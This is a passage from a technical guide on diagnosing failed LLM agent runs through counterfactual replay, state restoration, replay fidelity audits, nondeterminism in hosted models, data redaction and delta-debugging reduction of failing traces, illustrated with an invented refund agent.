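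The refund run with two errors is the reverse case. Correcting only one error still leaves the run failing, so it may seem that neither error caused the failure. Shapley values would assign the two errors equal shares of responsibility.

A twelve-step run has 4,096 possible sets $A$, so Shah samples orders at random instead of testing every set. He has validated the method only on synthetic models with a known answer. The method clearly defines shared blame, but there is no evidence yet of how well it works on a deployed agent's failures.

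### Scoring diagnoses by whether they repair the run

In October 2026, Canale and Soulis, in *ReplayRCA* (2026), used counterfactual replay to compare models as diagnosers. A diagnoser receives the task, the agent's instructions, the list of tools and the full trace of a failed run. It has to name one step $t$ and one replacement action $a'$. The benchmark restores the state, executes the replacement and lets the original agent continue $k=5$ times. With $Y_j$ equal to 1 when continuation $j$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, the score is

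$$\hat\rho(t,a')=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}Y_j(t,a')-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}Y_j(t,a_t)$$

The second term is the placebo, which uses the agent's own action $a_t$ at the same step. Canale and Soulis call the difference *causal repair* and report it in percentage points. They remove explanatory text from the replacement action so that a diagnoser can't use it to give the agent advice.

The runs take place in a simulated back office of an online shop, where agents handle late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. The late-delivery tasks contain traps similar to the one in the refund example, including outdated policies. A program compares the final refunds, emails and stock levels with the correct ones. Canale and Soulis first kept only tasks that an agent failed at least two times out of three. They then replayed each failed run from its first irreversible action, without a correction, and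 dropped it if more than one of five continuations succeeded. This left 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps.

The table shows five of the 13 models tested, plus a baseline that picks a random step and replays the agent's own action. The last column shows how often a model chose the consensus step, the step most of the other models chose.

| Diagnoser | Success after replacement | Causal repair | Chose the consensus step |
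|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 55.8% | +51.3 | 79% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.6% | +45.2 | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.7% | +42.9 | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.7% | +36.1 | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34.5% | +32.3 | 68% |
| Random step, original action | 27.7% | −0.6 | – |

Grok 4.7 had the best score, but none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after correction for multiple tests. The models also ran with different reasoning settings. Claude Haiku 5.5's score rose from +32.3 to +47.4 when Canale and Soulis let it reason for longer, but they didn't run the larger Claude models at that setting. So the benchmark is better evidence about the method than about which model to choose.

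The random-step baseline shows why the placebo has to use the same step as the correction. Replaying a random step succeeded 27.7% of the time, but the placebo removed only 4.5 points from Grok's score. This is probably because a random step often comes before the mistake, so the agent gets another chance to avoid it. A placebo at the mistaken step keeps the mistake. Subtracting 27.7 points from every model's score would have penalised the diagnosers that found the mistaken step.

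One 44-step run shows how much the exact correction matters. The agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Nine of the models replaced the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one for the placebo. Three models went back to step 34 and had the agent look up an order. Two chose the same order and got three successes, while the third chose a different order and got one. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund at step 42. The agent then failed all five times but succeeded in three of five placebo replays, so the correction did harm, which the five failures alone would not have shown.

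Always choosing the final step scores well against the labels of some other benchmarks but does badly here. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to replace the final action, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. The model could still repair runs that were missing one action at the end. When models chose the final step themselves, the repair worked 90% of the time.

GPT-6 Astra ranked first in agreement with the consensus step but eighth in causal repair. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.43. Canale and Soulis take this as a sign that agreeing about where a run went wrong differs from being able to repair it. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the repair ranking is noisy. When they split the 62 runs into random halves and ranked the models by causal repair on each, the two rankings had an average correlation of just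 0.47, so even a ranking based on a very good label might not have matched the repair ranking closely. The two measures also agree somewhat on individual runs, where corrections at the consensus step averaged +48.1 points and corrections elsewhere averaged +30.5.

The refund example shows the better reason to keep the two apart. When an agent skips a policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40, Canale and Soulis accept that the run can be repaired at either step, but their score doesn't identify which one caused the failure. They also have a second track, in which models supervise a run as it happens.

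All 62 failures come from small agents in one simulation, and 41 come from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, 210 attempts produced only three repeated failures, and the agent succeeded in 60% to 80% of unchanged replays. Five continuations may therefore be too few to confirm which step caused a stronger agent's occasional failures, because the placebo will often succeed too.

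### Whether claims about causes need an experiment

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) calls for experiments of this kind to become a research standard. A finished trace shows only one history and one outcome. A reader may notice a feature that often precedes failure, but can't tell from the trace whether the run would have succeeded without it. Researchers already define a decisive step by what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, so the paper argues that they should run that alternative instead of having a judge imagine it.

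Counts from finished runs can mislead. In a collection of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks reached the agent through the response of an online service. This doesn't show that agents trust such responses too much, because the benchmark's designers had put the attack in a service response in 84.6% of the tasks that the researchers could classify. After the researchers adjusted for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio between service responses and local files was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show a difference in either direction.

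The proposed experiment keeps the environment fixed and changes only the history the agent sees. In the refund example, a developer could replace the outdated policy in the context with the current one. The developer could also keep the outdated text but present it as a message from the customer, to see whether the agent trusts it because it came from the policy tool. Replacing earlier messages with harmless text of the same length would test whether context length is the problem. The developer could also insert the outdated policy into a run where the agent had read the current one and see whether the run now fails.

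Such experiments can find effects that a reader of the trace would probably miss. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), which Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models explicitly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it came from a user, a tool or memory than when the identical claim appeared as their own earlier thought.

Under their standard, researchers can use a method that reads traces instead of running a new experiment for every failure, provided they have validated the method against a representative set of executed experiments. That seems the right compromise for claims about why agents fail in general. Researchers should also measure and report how faithfully they restore the state, which none of the replay methods Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed does.

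Whether a single bug needs an experiment depends on the claim. The refund trace is enough to show that the €27 came from the outdated policy. But a developer who plans to fix only the policy search also needs to know whether the agent would have paid the right amount after reading the current policy, and the trace can't show that.

### What it costs to test every step

Testing all the steps of a run soon becomes expensive. Suppose the run has $T$ steps, each step gets one correction and one placebo with $k$ continuations each, and every continuation is as long as the rest of the original run. The agent then has to take

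$$2k\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t)=kT(T-1)$$

further steps, which is $k(T-1)$ times the length of the original run. With five continuations, the twelve-step refund run needs 120 continuations and 660 steps, or 55 times the original. A run of 66 steps needs 660 continuations and 21,450 steps, or 325 times the original. Testing every step of the 62 runs in ReplayRCA would take about 41,000 continuations, whereas Canale and Soulis used 6,258 for their entire study.

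Five continuations of each kind can confirm a correction that nearly always works when the original action nearly always fails, but a developer needs about 95 of each to reliably distinguish a 60% success rate from a 40% one. Testing many steps also produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, twelve independent tests have a 46% chance of producing at least one. The best result is therefore worth repeating with fresh continuations before building a test on it. *VERSE* (2026) describes a modest version of this precaution for coding agents, in which a repair counts only if a second replay also solves the task.

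Reading the trace first avoids most of the reruns. Testing three candidate steps from a judge takes 30 continuations, however long the run is. If none of the judge's candidates is convincing, the developer can rerun the agent from every tenth step without writing any corrections. A large fall in the success rate between two of these points shows which part of the run to examine.

### Edits and actions that can spoil the experiment

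A correction can put the agent in a situation it would never have reached by itself. At step 9 of the refund run, the context contains the outdated policy and a calculation that gives €27. After the replacement, it also contains an €18 payment that the agent appears to have made. The agent might notice the mismatch and send another €9. The edit would have caused that failure, so it would reveal little about how the agent behaves after its own decisions. Replacing the calculation as well would make the history consistent, but the developer would then have changed two steps.

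Editing the context can also make the agent's history inconsistent with the environment. Suppose the developer restores the state after the €27 payment and edits the context so that the agent appears to have read the current policy. The history now includes the right rule, but the environment contains a payment that breaks it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call such a combination off-support, meaning outside the situations that normal runs produce. To measure the full effect of the policy choice, the developer has to restore the state from before step 3 and run the agent from there, so that the new run produces both the history and the payment.

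Some actions are unsafe to repeat. Ten continuations from step 3 on the live system could send the customer ten refunds, and restoring a copy of the database won't reverse a payment or recall an email. Shah doesn't cover real tools with side effects, and Canale and Soulis use a simulation. Without a simulated payment service, a developer can still test step 3 by letting the agent read documents and stopping each continuation when the agent requests a payment. The amount in the request shows whether the agent would have paid €18, but the developer won't learn what it would have done afterwards.

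## Restoring the state before the failure

A counterfactual replay starts from a state that usually no longer exists. To test a month later whether the hypothetical refund agent opens the right policy, a developer has to restore it to its state after step 2, with the same complaint, the same order, both versions of the policy and no refund issued. *Replay fidelity* is how closely a restored run matches the original, as measured by a stated comparison. The choice of comparison matters because a restored run can print the same text as the original while its database holds different data.

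### What the developer has to restore

Pakhomov and Nijkamp separate the environment's data from its process state, which is what the running programs hold in memory, such as open connections and the current position in a stream of random numbers. The history the agent sees is a third component. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain that a model's output is repeatable only if its weights, context, method of choosing tokens, random numbers and details of numerical computation all stay the same.

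| What to restore | In the refund example | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment data | The order, the payment records, both policies | The agent finds an order with a refund on it |
| Process state | The clock, the login token, the open session, the random-number position | The order looks a month late, or the payment service rejects the token |
| History | The instructions, the complaint, the tool descriptions, the results of steps 1 and 2 | The agent chooses from a different context |
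| Model and settings | The model version, the temperature, the harness | The developer tests a different agent |

A seed restores only a small part of this state because, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, it can't keep a web page or a database row from changing. The harness also has to be restored, since a new parsing or retry rule can turn the same model output into a different tool call. Chen and colleagues include the runnable system and its configuration with each TraceElephant trace, but few companies do this with their own logs.

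### Re-execution, snapshots and recorded results

| Method | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Re-executing the prefix | Run the recorded actions again in a fresh environment | Results that differ the second time |
| Loading a snapshot | Load a copy of the state saved during the original run | Everything outside the copy, such as remote services |
| Serving recorded results | Restart the agent and answer its calls from the trace | The environment, which the replayed calls never change |

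Re-execution works well when the starting point is easy to recreate. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) used it on coding agents that fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified. For each of 708 continuations, the study started a fresh container (an isolated environment with its own files and programs) and reran the recorded commands, 11,702 in all. The return codes matched in 99.99% of cases, and 707 of the 708 command sequences had no mismatch. A return code only shows whether a command succeeded or what kind of error it hit. Two directory listings can return the same code but list different files, so matching codes are better evidence that the commands worked than that the files were identical.

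The refund agent is harder to restore because re-execution needs a copy of the database from before step 1 and a way to avoid repeating any payment. Re-execution can also be slow. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that restoring a coding agent this way took 14.2 seconds on average in tests. About half of that time went to repeating the recorded actions, and most of the rest went to restarting the agent and reloading its indexes.

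Developers also need to check the restored state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp criticise a study that rebuilt states at 590 points in agent runs and verified them with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from data. The study computed the hash from the task and the recorded code, so two rebuilds from the same task and code always had the same hash, even if they contained different data. To detect such differences, the hash has to be computed from the rebuilt state.

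A snapshot avoids repeating the actions, but it has to include both files and process memory. Docker's usual method of saving a container, like Git, preserves files but not running programs. If a developer rolls back only the files, a program that is still running may hold the contents of files that no longer exist. Dong and colleagues measured average restore times of 0.42 and 0.64 seconds for two existing sandboxes that save both parts. Their own system takes under 2 milliseconds because it saves only what has changed since the last snapshot. Half a second is fast enough for an occasional regression test. The harder requirement is keeping the overhead low enough to take snapshots routinely, since developers have to take them before they know that a run will fail.

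The checkpoints built into agent frameworks often don't capture the full state. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Planarian* that these checkpoints save the conversation and the workflow's progress, but rewinding a conversation doesn't undo a database update. Restoring files can also fail without raising an error. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, the program kept using the databases it held in memory. They noticed only because they compared the restored state with the saved one.

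Serving recorded results is the safest method for an agent that spends money, since the replayed calls never leave the developer's machine. Luan and colleagues' SymTrace works this way and stops the replay at the first request that doesn't match the recording. In 71% of their 536 cases, it reused only two or three recorded events before making live calls. It reproduced the original failure 9.8 percentage points more often than a full restart in those cases, and 25.7 points more often when it reused nine or more events.

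Recorded results restore the agent's context but leave the outside world unchanged. This hardly matters for the first two steps of the refund run, which only read data. If a developer replayed the run past step 9 this way, the agent's context would show a €27 payment that the test database had never received. Luan and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to cases where someone has reset, isolated or restored the relevant outside state.

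The recordings are also of little use after the chosen step, because the agent may act differently from then on. Gonuguntla switched to a different model 30% of the way through a run. In about three-quarters of cases, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one. On average, only 3% to 8% of the remaining actions came before the first difference, so the recorded results for the rest came from a different sequence of actions.

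The methods work best together. A developer could load a copy of the refund database from before the run, serve the recorded results of steps 1 and 2, and connect the agent to working test tools from step 3 onward. Crab, a system mentioned in *Resume Means Resume* (2026), combines two of these methods by restoring the agent's sandbox and supplying cached responses so that the agent doesn't repeat completed actions.

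### An audit of 71 failed runs

*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, November 2026) measured how much the result of a replay depends on what the developer compares. Liu and Lu took all 71 failures from an archive of 147 AppWorld runs in which a 2024 version of GPT-4o acted by writing Python code. They executed the recorded code again without a model, so any difference had to come from the environment or the way they restored it.

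They tried to reproduce each of the 71 runs twice under each of two setups, making 284 attempts. The first setup used the declared settings, including the seed 123. The second also reset the random seed to 123 before every interaction. They counted a run as reproduced only if both attempts matched the archive in all printed output, in 12 files of database changes, and in the checker's verdict and test counts. The table shows how many runs met this standard and two weaker ones.

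| What had to match | Declared settings | Seed reset before each interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

Login tokens, the strings that prove an agent has logged in, caused most of the gap of 26 runs. AppWorld gives them random expiry times, which appeared in the printed output of 25 runs and didn't match the archive. When Liu and Lu executed the rest of the code in those runs, 24 ended with the right database changes and verdict, and the other ran out of time. It still isn't safe to ignore differences in text, because a live agent reads the text and may react to it, while the recorded code does the same thing whatever is printed.

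Under the declared settings, four runs printed the right text and got the right verdict, but the phone app's tables held different data, including different password-reset codes. Someone who compared only the transcript and the score would have accepted all four. Liu and Lu didn't test whether these differences would change the result of a repair.

Even a match on all three comparisons can be misleading, because two restorations that both match can respond differently to the same program. One run logged in 20 times and passed the strictest standard under both settings, although resetting the seed before each interaction gave every login the same token and the declared settings produced 20 different ones. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out of the current session and tried to reuse the first token. With the repeated seed, the logout had also cancelled the first token, so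 the app rejected the call. With the declared settings, the first token still worked, and the program added one playlist row.

The audit covers one old version of AppWorld and one set of runs, so its percentages probably won't carry over to other systems. The better match also doesn't prove that the original software reset the seed each time. Developers working on other systems should still save the final state before running the checker. When Liu and Lu exported the database changes after the checker had run in the same process, the number of matches fell from 42 to 35 and from 68 to 58, because the checker had changed which database the export function read.

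### When identical copies are all wrong

Several copies loaded from the same snapshot can behave alike even when the restoration is wrong, so comparing them is not a sufficient test. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found such a case in a simulated environment where tool calls fail at random, using a fixed script in place of the model. From each of 24 states, they compared the original run's continuation with continuations from a snapshot. The snapshots were identical byte for byte, and every restored process started with the same seed as the original run.

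| Comparison | 5% of tool calls fail | 20% of tool calls fail |
|---|---|---|
| States where the five copies agreed with one another | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| States where the restored run differed from the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| The same, after also restoring the random-stream position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

A random-number generator produces a fixed sequence from its seed. If the original run has used 12 numbers by the time of the snapshot, it continues with the 13th, but a restored process that starts again from the seed gets the 1st. All five copies make this same mistake, so they meet the same tool failures and agree perfectly with one another. Seeding each process therefore hid the problem. Without a seed, the copies disagreed in 17 and 22 of the 24 states, which would have revealed it.

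The restored runs matched the live run about as often as runs with unrelated random numbers would have. If each call fails with probability $p$, two unrelated runs of $n$ calls have the same pattern of failures with probability

$$\bigl(p^2+(1-p)^2\bigr)^n$$

At a 5% failure rate, two unrelated runs have a 90.5% chance of matching when there is one call, but about a 50% chance when there are seven. Across the 24 states, Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculated that unrelated runs would differ in about 45% of cases at the lower failure rate and 84% at the higher one. The restored runs differed in 38% and 83% of cases, respectively.

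Re-executing the prefix with the same seed matched the live run in all 24 states because it draws the same random numbers. Comparing final scores would not have revealed a problem with any method, because the script retried each failed call until it worked, so the score never changed. A real agent might give up or choose another tool after a failed call, but this experiment didn't include a model, so it can't show how often that happens.

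### What a replay certificate reports

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to publish a *replay certificate*, a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run that didn't come from the same snapshot. The reference can be the live run or a run from a state rebuilt by re-executing the prefix. Researchers must also report the script that drove both runs, what they compared, and how many restorations they attempted, including those that failed to start. They should set the acceptable rate before they see the results.

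A certificate needs evidence that the comparison can detect an error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp changed one field of the state in each of 45 trials, and their hash comparison caught all 45. This test covers only fields in the snapshot, so it could not have revealed the missing random-stream position.

When a deployed agent fails, a developer can use the trace of the run to check whether the state before the failure has been restored correctly. After restoring the refund agent's state to the end of step 2, the developer can execute the recorded actions from step 3 onwards against test services and compare each result with the trace. If the policy search returns the current document instead of the outdated one, the restoration has failed, and there is no point in running the agent from that state.

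Finding zero mismatches in 24 states is only moderately reassuring, because even if those states were a random sample, the true mismatch rate could be as high as 14%. A certificate also applies only to the continuations that somebody tested. In the AppWorld token experiment, an extra logout exposed a difference that did not appear anywhere in the original run.

### Why hosted models vary at temperature zero

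Even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the token with the highest score, the same context can produce different text. This can happen because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the last digits. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

Model servers process several requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which they add numbers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a model can therefore give tokens slightly different scores when the same prompt runs alone and when it runs in a batch. If the two highest-scoring tokens are nearly tied, this difference is enough to swap them, which can change the agent's tool call.

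Customers of a hosted model can't control the batch size, because it depends on how many other people are using the service. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Willison (2025) quotes, identifies this changing load as the main reason nearly all hosted models' output varies. Companies that run their own models can avoid the problem with software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that such systems produce bit-for-bit identical output. It also warns that a provider may replace a model without changing its name, and no customer setting can prevent that.

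The amount of variation differs greatly between systems. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), repeated prompts at temperature 0 gave different outputs about a quarter of the time with GPT-4o mini and less than a tenth of the time with Llama 3.1 8B. Both models are old, and the test measured single replies, whereas an agent makes many calls in a row. Gonuguntla restored coding agents at temperature 0 and let the same model continue. A model with 4 billion parameters departed from its original actions in 90% to 96% of continuations, and one with 14 billion did so in about half. The two models also used different compressed number formats, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from that of the model.

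Setting a seed may not make a hosted model's replies reproducible either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests again with the same seed to a hosted model at temperature 1, and none of the four comparable replies matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 replies matched. Four replies is a small sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed, but a developer would have the same problem if it did.

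### When matching distributions is enough

Most regression tests don't need an exact replay. The refund test measures how often the agent opens the outdated policy, so the restored state only has to give each outcome the same probability as the original state did. Exact replay matters when a developer wants to change one thing and attribute any difference between two single runs to that change. Without it, a random tool failure in one of the runs could have caused the difference.

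To replay a run exactly, the developer restores the position in the random number stream, but to estimate a probability, the developer gives each continuation its own random numbers. Five continuations that share a seed and meet the same tool failures aren't independent observations, and a developer who treats them as independent will be too confident in the result.

Showing that the two distributions match takes many runs. If the agent fails 30% of the time from both the original state and the restored one, 100 runs from each still give a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points on the difference. In planning a larger experiment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimated that showing two conditions to be equal within 5 points could take around 1,500 effective pairs of runs. In deployment, the agent ran from the original state only once, so there is no original failure rate to compare with.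 The best substitute is probably to rebuild the state by a second method, such as re-executing the prefix, and check that the agent fails about as often from there.

Server load might affect the model's token probabilities as well as individual replies. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats the variation as a shift in these probabilities and notes that it may affect performance above temperature 0. A comparison of corrected runs with placebo replays, which keep the agent's original action, is safer if the two alternate than if one group runs on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Alternating also protects the comparison if the provider changes the model overnight.

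### Outside services and other users

A developer can sometimes reverse changes in outside services. Planarian, a system built by Guo and colleagues, does this for outside databases with compensating actions, which are operations that undo earlier ones. Before each change, it saves the old values of the affected rows, and afterwards it records which rows changed. To restore an earlier state, it undoes the changes in reverse order. It rejects any call it can't undo. Their prototype handles database commands, and in their tests on system and database administration it added 1% to 3% to the time an agent needed.

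The guarantee depends on nobody else changing the data that the agent can read or write, but in a live shop other people change it constantly. If a colleague corrects the customer's address after the snapshot, restoring the old row will erase the correction. If the shop has changed its prices, leaving the new ones in place will give the agent a different problem from the one it failed on. Developers should therefore restore old states only into a separate copy of the data.

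Tool calls that cannot be undone need a replacement. *ACRFence* (2026) proposes logging them. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the logged one, ignoring details such as request numbers and timestamps. If the two calls mean the same thing, the system returns the recorded response without executing the call again. If the amount or the recipient has changed, the system blocks the call until somebody explicitly starts a new branch. The refund agent would therefore get the old receipt if it requested €27 again. An improved agent would request €18, for which no recorded response exists, so the developer needs a simulated payment service.

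A simulation can leave out a detail that the failure depends on. Liu and Lu built two copies of a simulated file system, one of which omitted the record of the current folder. Their visible contents matched, but the same command then created a file in a subfolder in one copy and in the top folder in the other. Similarly, a simulated payment service that accepts every request immediately can't reproduce a failure that began with a timeout.

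Even with the right data, the restored state can differ from the original because time has passed. Login tokens from the original run will have expired, so the developer needs test credentials that behave like the originals. The test clock should also be set to the original date. Otherwise, in a test run thirty days later, an order that was three days late will look thirty-three days late, and the agent may reasonably follow a different rule.

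### Personal data

The restored refund state contains a customer's name, address, purchases and complaint. A company may keep its regression tests for years and let many developers run them, so it has good reason to remove personal data first, even though the failure may depend on that data.

The login tokens in AppWorld show how this can happen. When Liu and Lu forced the current token to equal the first one, the app rejected the later calls under both settings. When they forced the tokens to differ, it accepted the calls under both settings in the one pair of attempts that finished. A redaction tool that replaces every token with the same placeholder also makes the tokens equal. Similarly, if an agent failed because it confused two customers, replacing both names with "CUSTOMER" either hides the mistake or makes it unavoidable.

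The replacements should therefore preserve the relations between values. Each name should always get the same substitute, and no two names should share one. Moving every date by the same number of days keeps the intervals intact, but the policy dates have to move along with the order dates, or an order may fall under the wrong version of a policy. Amounts are hard to change in the refund example because the error is in the amount itself, €27 instead of €18. Free text is even harder to change because a customer's spelling, language or anger may have influenced the agent. Even a new name slightly changes the model's token probabilities.

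While the original state still exists, the developer can measure how redaction affects the failure by running the agent several times from both versions. If the agent opens the outdated policy in 6 of 20 runs from the original state and in none of 20 from the redacted one, the redaction has probably removed something the failure depended on. The developer can then put back one kind of information at a time, using invented values, until the failure returns.

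## Reducing the trace to the smallest state that still fails

A restored state contains everything the agent could read or change, and most of it usually has nothing to do with the failure. The copied database behind the invented refund agent might hold thousands of orders and dozens of documents, but the agent's mistake was to open an outdated compensation policy when a current one was available. A developer can remove the rest piece by piece, checking each time that the agent still makes the mistake. The goal is a *minimal reproducible state*, one where removing anything more would stop the agent from making the mistake.

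A small state is easier to read. Someone looking at two policies and one order will probably notice the dates on the policies within a minute. It also usually takes less compute to run, because the model rereads its context at every step and an agent that behaves randomly needs many runs. A test with a small state breaks less often for unrelated reasons, whereas a test that loads the whole database will stop working when a colleague renames a column in a table the agent never reads.

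Reducing the trace may not lower the cost. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) cites a study by Weinberger and Hozez in which removing 38% of the tokens in tool outputs coincided with a 6.8% higher bill. The agents may have fetched the missing content again.

### How ddmin works

Removing one item at a time is slow when there are thousands of items. Delta debugging, which Hildebrandt and Zeller used on the Mozilla crashes, tries large blocks first. Its main algorithm, *ddmin*, takes a list of items that together produce a failure, such as lines of a file or messages in a conversation. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DDOR*, use a compact version:

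1. Divide the list into $n$ blocks of about equal size, starting with $n=2$.
2. Remove one block and test whether the remaining items still fail.
3. If they do, keep the shorter list, lower $n$ by one (but not below 2) and return to item 1.
4. If they don't, put the block back and try removing the next one.
5. If every block has to stay, double $n$, up to the number of items, and return to item 1.
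6. Stop when each block is a single item and every one has to stay.

The original algorithm also tests each block by itself, which is much faster when one small block contains the whole cause.

The result is *1-minimal*, meaning that it fails but stops failing if any single item is removed. For a set of items $S$,

$$\text{test}(S)=\text{FAIL} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{test}(S\setminus\{u\})=\text{PASS} \ \text{ for every } u\in S$$

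A 1-minimal set is not necessarily the smallest set that fails. Removing items in a different order might lead to a smaller one, and it may be possible to remove two items together even if removing either one alone makes the failure disappear.

This second possibility disappears if the failure is monotone, meaning that adding items to a failing set never makes it pass. No smaller part of a 1-minimal set can then fail. *SkillReducer* (2026) assumes monotonicity when it uses ddmin to shorten the descriptions that tell an agent when to use a skill. The assumption is doubtful for agent failures, since one more document can easily give the agent the hint it needed.

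### What developers can remove from an agent's state

An agent's state has more parts than a crashing web page, and they depend on one another.

| What the developer removes | Example from the refund agent | What can make the result invalid |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier step | A search that found nothing useful | The tool's result remains without the call |
| A message | The customer's remark about the website | A "yes, please" remains without the question it answered |
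| A document | The returns policy | The search index still lists the document |
| A tool | The tool that changes addresses | The history still contains a call to it |
| Database rows | The customer's record | An order remains without its customer |

Some model services reject a conversation that contains a tool result without its call, so the agent never runs. Zeller and Hildebrandt give such cases a third test outcome, "unresolved", which ddmin treats as not failing. As a result, ddmin may keep both the call and the result, because removing either one alone makes the conversation invalid. The simplest solution is to treat the two as a single item.

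Grouping doesn't solve every problem of this kind. *Validity-Preserving Delta Debugging via Generator Trace Reduction* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a website that asks for a new password twice and crashes if the password contains the letter "c". The failing input is "abc" on two lines. Deleting any continuous piece leaves an input that isn't two identical lines, so the site rejects it before reaching the bug. The paper's method instead shortens the process that generated the input and runs it again. If the shortened process adds only the "c", it still writes the password twice, which produces a valid input of "c" on two lines.

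The same approach suits agents. A developer can delete documents or database rows from the starting state and rerun the agent, instead of deleting messages from a finished conversation. The agent and its tools then produce a consistent history. This works only if the agent still reaches the failure often enough from the earlier starting point.

### The refund example, step by step

For the refund agent, the developer first tries removing steps 1 and 2, in which it looked up the customer and the order. The agent can repeat these look-ups, and suppose it opens the outdated policy about as often as before. The instructions and the tools stay, since they are part of the agent that the test is meant to check. That leaves eight items:

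1. the customer's request
2. the late order
3. the customer's other orders
4. an earlier conversation with the customer
5. the outdated compensation policy
6. the current compensation policy
7. the returns policy
8. the rules of the loyalty scheme

If the failure were perfectly repeatable, the search would go as follows.

| Items left | Blocks | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 1–4, 5–8 | 2 | Both blocks have to stay |
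| 1–8 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 2 | Items 3 and 4 can go |
| 1, 2, 5–8 | 1–2, 5–6, 7–8 | 3 | Items 7 and 8 can go |
| 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1–2, 5–6 | 2 | Both blocks have to stay |
| 1, 2, 5, 6 | Single items | 4 | All four have to stay |

After 13 tests, the state consists of two policy documents, one order and the request. Without the order, the agent asks the customer for an order number and never looks for a policy.

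For each candidate state, ddmin must check whether the agent opens the outdated policy when the current one is also available. If it checked only whether the agent opens the outdated policy, it would remove the current policy and finish with three items, because the agent opens the outdated policy every time the current one is missing. No agent could pass a test built from that state, because it wouldn't contain a right answer.

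### When the failure doesn't happen every time

ddmin assumes that a set of items either fails or doesn't, but an agent may fail in some runs and succeed in others from the same state. If the failure occurs 80% of the time, a single run misses it one time in five. A developer can run each candidate $m$ times and count it as failing if at least $k$ runs fail. When each run fails with probability $p$, this rule detects the failure with probability

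$$\sum_{i=k}^{m}\binom{m}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{m-i}$$

For $p=0.8$, "at least 3 failures in 5 runs" detects the failure 94% of the time.

If the developer misses a real failure in a candidate, the final state will contain something unnecessary, which is inconvenient. If a candidate seems to fail but no longer reproduces the original failure, the developer discards something essential and continues from the wrong state.

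In the refund search, 2 of the 13 candidates keep the failure. If each of these fails 80% of the time, single runs detect both with a probability of 64%, and the 3-in-5 rule detects both with a probability of 89%. If each of the other 11 candidates still fails 20% of the time, the 3-in-5 rule wrongly accepts each one with a probability of about 6% and at least one with a probability of 48%. The developer should therefore retest any candidate that seems to fail before permanently discarding the removed items.

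With five runs per candidate, the search takes 65 runs instead of 13. Moving to the next candidate as soon as three results agree reduces this to about 47. For a longer list of 129 messages, if each pass can remove only the last message it tries, the search tests about 8,400 candidates, which takes about 42,000 runs at five runs each.

Rare failures need a different rule. If the agent opens the outdated policy in only 30% of runs, the 3-in-5 rule detects the failure just 16% of the time. Requiring at least 1 failure in 8 runs detects it 94% of the time, but also accepts 34% of candidates that fail in only 5% of runs. The test built from the reduced trace needs its own sample size.

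Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, faced the same problem with an elevator dispatcher, a small rover and a robot arm. They run each candidate 30 times and group the failures by type, so that a different type of failure doesn't count. A candidate must produce the original type of failure nearly as often as the full input does. For a failure seen in 80% of the original runs, the threshold is about 70%. Statistical tests must also find no difference in the failure's measured characteristics, though Valle and colleagues acknowledge that these tests may miss a difference when few runs fail. They don't claim 1-minimality, because a second search could end with a different result.

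The repeated runs are slow. Valle and colleagues also tried 50 runs per candidate, but stopped doing so because a single search could take more than 24 hours. A faster version of their method runs each new candidate once and continues reducing if that run fails. It does the 30-run check later and returns to an earlier candidate if necessary.

In all six elevator tests, the reduced inputs reproduced the failure more often than the originals did. Valle and colleagues attribute this to removing earlier events that add randomness. Something similar could happen with agents, since a shorter run gives the agent fewer chances to take another path. A higher failure rate makes the test more sensitive, but it no longer shows how often the deployed agent fails. The developer should measure the reduced test's failure rate on fresh runs, because the search favours candidates that happened to fail often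 during testing.

### Reducing prompts

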